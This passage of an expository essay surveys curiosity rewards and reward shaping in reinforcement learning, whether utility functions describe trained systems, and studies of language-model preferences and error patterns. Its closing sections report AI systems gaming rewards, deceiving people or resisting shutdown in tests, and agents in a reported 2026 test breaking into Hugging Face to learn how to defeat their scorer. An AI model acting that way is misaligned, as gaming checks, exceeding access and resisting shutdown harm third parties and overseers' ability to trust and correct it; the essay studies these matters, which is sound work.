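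| What the system was rewarded for | Average error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar patterns (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Visiting squares it had seldom visited | 5.59 |
| An immediate drop in its prediction error | 2.94 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar locations (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Errors above the predicted minimum | 1.86 |
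| Errors above the true minimum, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 |

The system rewarded for prediction errors did no better than guessing, because it spent nearly all its time among the random patterns. Systems given several other curiosity rewards also did worse than one that moved at random. The small, open grid suits random movement, so the ranking might differ in a larger world.

Subtracting the noise stops a system from wasting time on what it can't learn, but the system can still waste time learning things that are irrelevant to its objective. If the television showed thousands of episodes of a soap opera, the system could stay in the room forever, getting better at predicting the plot.

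### When the bonus competes with the task

Designers usually multiply the curiosity bonus by a weight, *λ*, before adding it to the task reward. The system then learns whatever behaviour earns the highest total, which may not be the behaviour that earns the most task reward.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead to procrastination. It uses a small game in which the player has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1 point. In one version, the player's *n*th step on a square earns a bonus of 0.025/*n*, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.5%. If the player is next to the goal, waiting one step reduces the value of the goal by about 0.005 points. But a second step on the same square earns 0.0125, a third earns about 0.008 and a fourth about 0.006. The player therefore does better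 to wait three steps than to finish immediately.

A smaller *λ* would prevent this, but no single value suits every task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that a setting that greatly improved scores on the Atari game James Bond lowered them on Yars' Revenge. The best value can also change during training, because a system may need to explore a lot before it finds any task reward and much less afterwards.

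The EIPO method automatically adjusts the balance between the task reward and the curiosity bonus. It trains two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other from the task reward plus the bonus. EIPO gives the task more weight if the policy with the bonus earns less task reward than the other, and gives curiosity more weight if it earns more.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where coloured dots appeared in new places each time. A system with an ordinary curiosity bonus kept visiting the dots and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did best, favouring curiosity until it found the goal and then shifting weight back to the task.

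Across 61 Atari games, a system with an ordinary curiosity bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring one without a bonus. With EIPO, the chance rose to 65%. EIPO also did about as well as the ordinary bonus on the games where curiosity helped most, so its advantage didn't come from abandoning exploration. This is good evidence that a designer can keep curiosity useful without tuning it for each task. However, EIPO compares the curious policy with another policy that is still learning, so it can't guarantee that either is close to the best possible.

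### A bonus that cancels out

Curiosity bonuses are one kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning toward an objective. Shaping can go wrong even when the extra rewards have nothing to do with curiosity. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for riding toward a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it headed toward the goal.

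The problem is easy to reproduce with two rooms. A robot starts in room A, one step from a goal that pays 5 points once and ends the task. Room B is one step away in the other direction. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. To encourage exploration, the designer gives the robot 1 point every time it enters B. If the robot goes straight to the goal, it earns 5. If it walks back and forth between A and B for ever, it earns a point on every second step, which is worth

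$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

The best policy is therefore never to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* a number, *Φ(s)*, called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s′*, its bonus is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

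$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *γ* is the discount, 0.9 in the example. If the designer gives B a potential of 1 and everywhere else a potential of 0, entering B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and returning to A earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9, and the loop earns zero in total. Going straight to the goal is still worth 5, so the robot finishes the task.

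The same cancellation happens on any route. If the robot takes *N* steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, leaving only those of the last and first states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the task goes on forever, discounting shrinks the first term on the right to zero. If the task ends in a state with zero potential, that term is also zero. The other term depends only on where the robot started, so it is the same for every route and can't affect which route is best.

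The proof holds for any task reward, so the same bonus would be harmless whether the goal was to cure a disease or make paperclips. If "subordinating" a drive means ensuring that a bonus doesn't change the best way to do the task, designers can do this for any task they can reward.

A bonus that adds nothing in the long run can still help a limited learner because it gives feedback earlier. Suppose the designer could set each state's potential to the reward the robot can expect from there. A state one step from the goal would have a potential of 5, a state two steps away 4.5 and a state three steps away 4.05. From two steps away, the bonus for moving closer would be 0.9 × 5 − 4.5 = 0, and the bonus for moving back would be 0.9 × 4.05 − 4.5 = −0.855, so the robot would find out immediately if it had gone the wrong way. A real designer usually has to guess the potentials, and poor guesses can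 slow learning even though they leave the best policy unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus might make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

### Making memory part of the state

Most curiosity rewards don't meet the conditions of the 1999 theorem. Its potential depends only on the agent's current state, but a curiosity reward also depends on what the agent has already seen. Entering room B might earn 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, although the room is the same.

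The original theorem also doesn't cover tasks that stop at a time limit. A robot in B when time ran out would keep the bonus for entering without receiving the penalty for leaving. Designers can fix this by setting the final potential to zero, but that doesn't help with bonuses that change as the agent learns.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, solve the problem by treating everything the agent has observed as part of its state. A robot in B for the first time is then in a different state from a robot that has been there a hundred times, so the designer can give the two states different potentials. They also divide the value of a state into two parts:

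$$V(s,h) = \big[V(s,h) - V(s,h_0)\big] + V(s,h_0)$$

Here *s* is the agent's physical situation, *h* is everything it has observed, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is what it knew at the start. *V* is the reward an ideal learner could expect from then on. The part in square brackets is the value of the information the agent has gathered. Lidayan and colleagues call the other part the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing since the start.

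Suppose a robot can open one of two boxes, one of which contains a prize worth 10. If it doesn't know which, it can expect to win 5 on average. If it has seen someone put the prize in the left box, it can expect to win 10, so the information is worth 5. If it has spent an hour watching static instead, it can still expect only 5. Rewarding prediction errors fails here because it rewards the robot for watching static as if it had learned something useful.

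Lidayan and colleagues study bonuses that follow the same formula as before but use a potential that depends on the agent's whole history. They prove that in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on many related tasks, a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best, and that any other form will change it for some set of tasks.

The other result is about ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system has to settle on a policy for one task. If the potential never falls and never rises above some limit, the best policy with the bonus will eventually be as close as the designer likes to the best policy without it.

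Lidayan and colleagues tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the system had tried. With a discount of 0.9, a system that has tried 20 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1 for pulling a new one and 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 for pulling an old one, so the bonus favors new levers. Once it has tried all 100, every pull gets the same bonus of −10, and only the real reward affects its choice. The system tried more levers than a system with no bonus and then settled on the one that gave the reward. When the researchers instead rewarded variety in its last ten pulls, it kept switching between that lever and useless ones.

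In another experiment, a car had to get out of a valley by first backing up the opposite slope to build momentum. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom taught the system to avoid the goal, because it could collect more bonuses by staying in the valley. Using the same distance as a potential in the 1999 form made the bonus harmless, but it didn't help. A bonus based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training did work. It rewarded the system for learning to get further up and had no effect once the car could get no further.

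Lidayan and colleagues also tested their theorem on meta-reinforcement learning. Each task had two levers, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90%, and the system had ten pulls. A potential based on how often it had pulled the lever that paid out first helped it learn a good strategy faster. When they added the same count directly to its reward, it learned to stay with that lever even if it was the worse one. A poorly designed bonus can therefore cause too little exploration as well as too much.

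The same approach can deal with the noisy TV. A designer could define the potential as the system's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases. Watching static wouldn't keep raising that accuracy, so the bonus would give the system no lasting reason to watch.

The result about ordinary reinforcement learning holds only "eventually", and the theorem sets no deadline. A system can soon run out of new levers, but the real world contains far more than any system could learn. A potential that measured general knowledge might therefore still be rising when the system is taken out of use.

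### Paying the bonus back

Designers may not know how to turn a complicated curiosity reward into a potential, so Forbes and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2024. The system receives its curiosity bonuses as usual during each attempt at the task, then receives a penalty at the last step that cancels them all. Because the penalty comes later and is discounted more, it has to be larger than the bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 1 received ten steps before the end requires a penalty of about 2.9.

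In this form, the method can teach a system that anything near the end of an attempt is bad, because that is where the penalty comes. Forbes and colleagues dealt with this by first subtracting the average bonus, so that gains and losses were about equally common. They compared the methods on the game with the key and the door, where each attempt could last up to 640 steps. These are the results for the version in which procrastination was most tempting:

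| Bonus | Training steps before it learned the task | Average steps per attempt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | 635 |
| Ordinary curiosity reward | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Never learned | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, after subtracting the average | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The system learned the task almost five times as fast with the adjusted method as with the ordinary bonus, and it finished each attempt more quickly. In an easier version, which the system could learn without any bonus, its attempts were slightly shorter with no bonus than with any of the curiosity methods.

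A perfect learner would ignore the bonuses, because they are later deducted from its reward. Forbes and colleagues delayed the deduction partly to make it hard to learn, so that the bonuses would still influence the system while it needed to explore. As with Sorg's simulated birds, the benefit depends on the learner being imperfect.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system trained with this method never scored a point on Montezuma's Revenge, because attempts at this game can be very long and the penalty needed to cancel a bonus grows exponentially with the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end would take a penalty of about 23,000. Cancelling each bonus after one step worked better, but still did worse than ordinary random network distillation.

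They also tried gradually reducing the bonus to zero by halfway through training. The system did well at first, but its scores fell as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. A system can therefore do well while still depending on the bonus, which is a warning for anyone who hopes, like Byrnes, to switch curiosity off once a system is capable. But this was only one game and one schedule, and the system was far from the kind of mind Byrnes imagined, which could understand why exploring was useful.

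The 2025 paper's own method corrects the curiosity bonus only when it conflicts with the task. The method separately estimates how much task reward and how much bonus the system can expect. If the bonus would lead the system to favor an action despite an unfavorable task estimate, the method reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this. If curiosity would discourage an action that is good for the task, the method raises the bonus.

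The best version, which introduced these corrections gradually, scored higher over 20 runs than ordinary random network distillation. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the methods were equally good. Forbes and colleagues prove that the corrections preserve the best policy, but the proof assumes that the system's estimates become accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. Because the estimates are poor early in training, the best version began with almost no corrections, which left the objective least protected when the system was exploring most.

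### Searching for novelty alone

These methods all try to stop curiosity from interfering with the objective, but *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes cases in which the objective interferes with the search. In its experiments, simulated evolution produced neural networks that steered a robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, networks whose robots finished closer to the exit were more likely to have offspring. But one hard maze had a dead end very near the exit, and the real way out first led away from the exit, so selection favoured robots that got stuck in the dead end.

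Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where earlier robots had, regardless of how close they came to the exit. In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary method about 56,000. In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary method in only 3. Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged walk. Lehman and Stanley concluded that ignoring the objective is sometimes the best way to reach it, though they admitted that this sounded strange.

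This is the best experimental support for the idea that a mind devoted to one goal would be a poor thinker. If the route to an ambitious goal usually leads away from it at first, a machine that always moves towards its goal will do worse than one that explores for the sake of exploring.

However, the losing method rewarded robots for being close to the exit, which in a maze with dead ends is different from the objective of reaching it. A machine that wanted to get out, and understood the value of information, could decide to explore every corridor for that reason. Novelty search itself used the objective as its stopping condition. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that could reach the exit, and novelty search found one. The maze also had walls, so robots soon ran out of new places to finish other than the exit. On an open plain, a robot could always finish somewhere new by going further away.

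Later methods combine novelty with quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts solutions by how they behave and keeps the best one of each kind. For a walking robot, it might keep the fastest gait that relies mainly on the left legs, the fastest that relies on the right legs, and so on. It keeps the slower of these gaits because they are different, and one of them may work best if the robot damages a leg.

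Go-Explore uses a similar idea on Montezuma's Revenge. It stores the situations it has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there. If it finds a better-scoring route to a situation, it replaces the old route. It scored more than 40,000 points, about five times as many as random network distillation, although it had the advantage of reloading saved positions while exploring. Both methods use the objective to choose among discoveries without requiring every step to make progress toward it.

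Other researchers have solved deceptive problems without rewarding novelty. They split the objective into many smaller tests and keep candidates that do very well on some of them, even if their overall score is poor. This preserves variety as a side effect, and every test still comes from the objective.

Another weakness of novelty search is that most new things are not worth trying. If a system can collect two pieces of wood, collecting three would be new, and so would four, then five. Lehman and Stanley later worked with Clune and Jenny Zhang on OMNI (2023), which asks a language model which tasks would be interesting given what the system can already do. In a simple game resembling Minecraft, OMNI learned more than systems that practised random tasks or chose tasks only by how fast they were improving at them.

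The language model learned what is interesting from human writing, so this approach partly depends on the writers' curiosity. But a designer could just as easily ask the model which tasks would teach the system something useful for making paperclips. The system would then explore widely, and its objective would determine where. Its exploration would only be as good as the model's judgement, and a system that trained long enough might learn to produce things the model wrongly judged interesting.

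### What the guarantees leave out

The shaping theorems show that certain curiosity bonuses don't change which policy is best under the reward the designer wrote down, even if that reward is flawed. If the reward is a camera's count of paperclips, the best policy with such a bonus is still the one that maximizes the camera's count. Better exploration may even help the system discover sooner that it can raise the count by showing the camera a photograph of paperclips.

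Most of the theorems are also about the best policy, which a real system may never reach. The robot in the two rooms first learns that entering B earns 0.9, and only later that leaving brings a penalty of 1. If its designer stops training before it learns about the penalty, it may go on visiting B. The bonuses that Forbes and colleagues cancel at the end of an attempt help because the system takes time to learn that they are worthless. Any bonus that changes how a system explores also changes the experience it learns from, and the theorems don't cover the lasting effects of this on a network.

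The theorems also don't cover what the system will do once training is over and the rewards stop. Two robots could both go straight to the goal whenever there is one, even if one cares only about the goal and the other also likes unfamiliar rooms, though not enough to delay finishing. Both would be optimal by the theorems' standard, and no test in the training building would tell them apart. In a building with no goal, the first might stand still while the second went exploring. Whether training on a shaped reward tends to produce the second kind of robot depends on how drives become final goals, which a proof about rewards can't settle.

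## Whether a utility function can describe the goals of trained systems

The designer of those two robots could say that they have the same goal, since both learned from the same reward, while someone who watched them in the empty building would say that they have different goals. Both could be right, because people mean at least three different things by "giving a machine a utility function".

A programmer can write a utility function into a system's code, as with the paperclip machine that chose between two presses. A developer can instead train a system with a reward and hope that it learns the intended goal. An observer can also look for a utility function that fits a finished system's choices, the kind Armstrong calls descriptive.

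A machine can have a utility function in one of these senses without having the one its designer wanted. The designer of the machine that got a bonus of 30 for every investigation wanted paperclips, but the machine's choices fit a utility function that counts paperclips and adds 30 for each investigation. So a curiosity drive doesn't stop an observer from using a utility function to describe a machine.

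### Heuristic soup

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala (2013), criticised the Singularity Institute for relying on the first approach. As they understood it, the institute wanted to develop a complete theory of safe AI and then build the AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Fox and Sotala pointed out that real designs, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems with various human-like drives and no single top-level goal. They thought a team willing to use imperfect heuristics would finish first, so somebody should work on making such systems safer. If the institute's plan had a 10% chance of achieving complete safety, they would prefer a plan with a 40% chance of achieving something 40% safe, because 40% of 40% is 16%.

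Yudkowsky replied that neither he nor Fox and Sotala knew how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" safe. He worried about systems that rewrite themselves many times. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of distorting the system's goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes and practically no chance of surviving a billion. A plan that seems 40% safe could therefore be certain to fail. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid this with a design whose changes didn't each carry a separate risk.

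His calculation assumes that every change carries the same risk. If the first change carried a 1% risk and each later change carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however many changes the system made. But the system would have to become much better at noticing damage to its own goals, and Wang's argument about derived goals gives a reason to doubt that it could.

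Fox and Sotala were right that the most capable systems would not come from a theory of ideal agents. Developers built them by training neural networks instead. Such systems may still pursue goals, since people also run on a mix of heuristics and some of them pursue one aim for decades.

Cannell agrees that a general learning machine could have any utility function, but he doesn't think anyone could program one in directly. A designer would have to start with an approximate set of rewards and then train the machine in just the right way. Evolution did something similar when it produced animals that roughly aim to have descendants, and Cannell thinks designers could probably produce a machine that roughly aims to make paperclips.

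He considers this unlikely to happen by accident, because "paperclip" is complicated to specify through rewards. Gaining knowledge and keeping one's options open are much simpler goals, so he expects machines that have them to be a more realistic danger. On this view, a designer can aim for almost any goal, but a failed attempt is more likely to produce a curious machine than one whose goal is to make paperclips.

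### The conditions for a utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an observer can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
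- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The last condition gives a way to find the numbers. The best outcome can have a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between some other outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that other outcome has a utility of 0.7.

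Many people in AI safety have argued that capable agents will come to meet these conditions because they would otherwise follow dominated strategies, which means doing worse than they could have done by their own standards. The person who paid to exchange apples, bananas and cherries in a circle was following one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result shows what follows if an agent meets the conditions, not that an agent which fails to meet them will lose anything. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does involve dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

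Completeness is the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose a robot has no preference between a painting and a sculpture, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change this. It might trade the painting and a dollar for the sculpture, then trade the sculpture for the painting, and end up a dollar poorer. But if it never accepts anything worse than what it has already given up, nobody can exploit its incomplete preferences in this way. Thornley thinks incomplete preferences could be useful, because an agent with complete preferences will often care whether somebody presses its shutdown button.

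A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Arrow's theorem also depends on assumptions that may not hold. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem, and that none of the results they cite fits it. He seems right about the theorems. Another critic asked him to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences that wouldn't seem stupid. The request is reasonable, but failing to imagine such a system wouldn't prove that it can't exist.

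Even an agent that meets all the conditions might not have a goal in the ordinary sense. An observer can fit a utility function to any behaviour, even a robot's random twitching, by giving a score of 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that coherence therefore doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there is still some pressure in that direction. This is plausible for an agent that can examine itself, since it would have a reason to change its preferences if it noticed that it was paying for a series of trades that left it where it started. But its new preferences could just as easily favour making discoveries as making paperclips.

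### When a useful habit becomes a goal

Human curiosity is a standard example of a means that became an end. Exploring helped our ancestors reproduce, but they didn't need to know this. An animal that liked exploring did as well as one that worked out the benefits each time, and it needed a much less powerful brain. People still like to satisfy their curiosity when it doesn't help them reproduce, as when they do crosswords.

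For the same reason, training can favour a simple liking. Suppose a system earns points for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. It can check whether it needs another key before fetching one, or fetch every key it sees. Each check takes time worth 1 point, and fetching a useless key wastes 10. If 1% of keys are useless, fetching every key loses only 0.1 points per key on average, so training will favour it. If half the keys later become useless, the same habit loses 5 points per key. A system that is still learning might drop the habit, but one that has finished training will probably keep it.

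Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested something very similar in 2022. They trained a system in mazes with more chests than keys, where another key was nearly always worth having. When they put it in mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. In another game, the system earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, so it had kept its skills while pursuing the wrong thing.

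These are old results from small networks, and a modern language model may not learn goals in the same way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn what people mean by "helpful" and "honest" before developers start training them to behave that way. Training therefore has a better chance of making them care about what developers intend. A system that already knows what a chest is for may be less likely to end up valuing keys for their own sake, though a model can still understand an idea without caring about it.

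Carlsmith also discusses more recent tests in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. The models mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task or follow values that people would recognise. But he thinks some of the results might show "terminalized" instrumental goals, such as a wish to survive for its own sake. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because a model trying to finish its task also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

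He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that trained systems will probably have strange motives, but is less pessimistic about the consequences. He would be very worried about a superintelligence that optimised the whole future for slightly wrong goals. But a system that refuses to deceive people or seize power could be safe even if it has many other odd drives. This suggests that designers might not need to control everything a system likes, though they would still need its refusals to hold in situations they had never tested.

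### Five hundred outcomes

If trained systems are bundles of habits, their preferences might contradict each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed a model two outcomes and made it choose one, swapping the order in case it favoured whichever came first.

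They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome got an average score, *m*, and a variance, *v*, which measures how much the score varies from one occasion to the next. The chance that the model chooses outcome *A* over outcome *B* depends on the gap between their average scores, measured against how much the scores vary:

$$\text{chance of choosing } A = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{v_A + v_B}}$$

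Here *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns *d* into a probability. If the average scores are 2 and 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences, like those among the apples, bananas and cherries, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets were circular. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

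Some of the preferences were disturbing. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so if the scores describe real values, training can produce a fairly coherent utility function that no designer chose.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results. In one scenario, the first starting situation had a 70% chance of leading to the good result and the second only 20%. Larger models valued the starting situations more closely in line with the results they were likely to lead to. But this can't show whether a model works out the value of a means each time or has come to value it for its own sake. A person who loves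 money for its own sake and a person who wants to buy a house may both prefer the job with the higher salary.

### Critics of the method

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested GPT-4o by repeating the comparison of lives from different countries. When the model had to choose a side, it favoured some countries, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time, for every pair of the 11 countries.

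This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o values people differently by nationality, but less so for the claim that its preferences are coherent, since a utility function can give every country the same score. The model may also have learned that the neutral answer is the acceptable one. Either way, a description of its values is not much use for predicting what it will do if the description depends on which answer options the researcher provides.

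In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven smaller models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. They found contradictions that random variation in a single set of preferences couldn't easily explain. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

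Chawla and colleagues often predicted a model's choices better by assuming that it switched between several consistent rankings. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. The combined answers of human volunteers looked like two or three rankings. Chawla and colleagues compare a model to a parliament, which can contradict itself even if every member is consistent.

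If that is right, a designer may have to ask which members are in control at a given moment. But the models also gave contradictory answers about city populations, where about five rankings were needed to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers. Those rankings are more likely to be different ways of guessing, since they can't be systems of values, and some of the apparent conflicts about lives could have a similar cause. The models were fairly small, so these results may not contradict the finding that larger models are more consistent.

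Models can also be inconsistent about other people's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, the clock plus $10 should be worth as much to them as the lamp. The models' answers were not consistent in this way. This is a reason not to treat their numbers as readings from an internal scale, though it doesn't show what the models themselves want.

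### Preferences that don't motivate

A utility function that predicts a model's choices in a questionnaire might have no effect on its other behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes for seven models. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of choices that weren't used to calculate them, so they reflected a real pattern in the models' answers.

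Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompts came in pairs, and each promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. One prompt in each pair offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other offered an outcome it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which prompt had produced it. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways.

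| Prompt tested | Compared with | How often judges preferred the work from the tested prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model likes | Offers an outcome it dislikes | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers to fund something harmful | Offers to fund nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the quality of the models' work clearly changed when something else in the prompt did. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but harmful offers still affected their work. People also have preferences they would state in a survey but never work overtime for. The safest conclusion is that the scores describe how these models answer a particular kind of question, and that a researcher who wants to know their goals has to observe what they do.

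### Scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a system with no stable goal should go wrong in many different ways. To separate the two, they divided a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other:

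$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its error-incoherence is 1. If a model answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, its squared bias and variance are both 100, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

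Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure for exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had more scattered errors.

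Model size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

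Averaging several answers reduces the variance. If the model that answers 100 or 120 averages ten attempts, its variance falls from 100 to 10 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09. Averaging is easy in an exam but often impossible when a system takes real actions, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that error-incoherence has little to do with ordinary incoherence. By this measure, a model that almost never made a mistake would count as very incoherent if its few mistakes were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion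 and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

The result about longer reasoning may also have a more mundane explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers look reasonable than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

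RobertM's objection is right about goals. A student who gives a different wrong answer every time may still want very much to pass. The tests also had clear right answers and, as far as Hägele and colleagues could tell, no serious mismatch between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where there is such a mismatch, it would come to dominate the errors of more capable models. A system trained with a badly chosen curiosity reward could therefore pursue the wrong thing more consistently as it improved.

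The study is still a reason not to assume that a system that ranks outcomes consistently will also act consistently over a long task. A model needs only one word to choose between two sentences, but writing a program can take hundreds of steps, and small deviations can add up. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so neither study's numbers describe the best current systems.

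### Curiosity and the scorer

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, wants its models to be curious. Its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company hopes to give its models, includes curiosity. The curiosity rewards in the game experiments were meant to make the system find more rooms, whereas Anthropic aims to shape a model's character. Its approach also differs from Musk's plan, because the constitution includes many other aims and gives a higher priority to not undermining human oversight. However, the document can't show whether training made Claude care about discoveries or only taught it to write like someone who does.

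An incident in July 2026 gives better evidence about what agents do when they want information. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and then reported on the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR. Most of the agents that took part in the attack wanted to know more about the automatic scorer, so that they could find better ways to defeat it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says she had expected to find that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to get those.

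The agents seem to have investigated the scorer because of the value of information, since knowing how it judged them could raise their scores. Nothing in Cotra's account requires them to have enjoyed finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this behavior from a machine that had no curiosity for its own sake. The agents' behavior also shows how far a trained system's aim can be from its designer's. OpenAI wanted to measure skill at legitimate tasks, but many agents tried to get a good score by other means.

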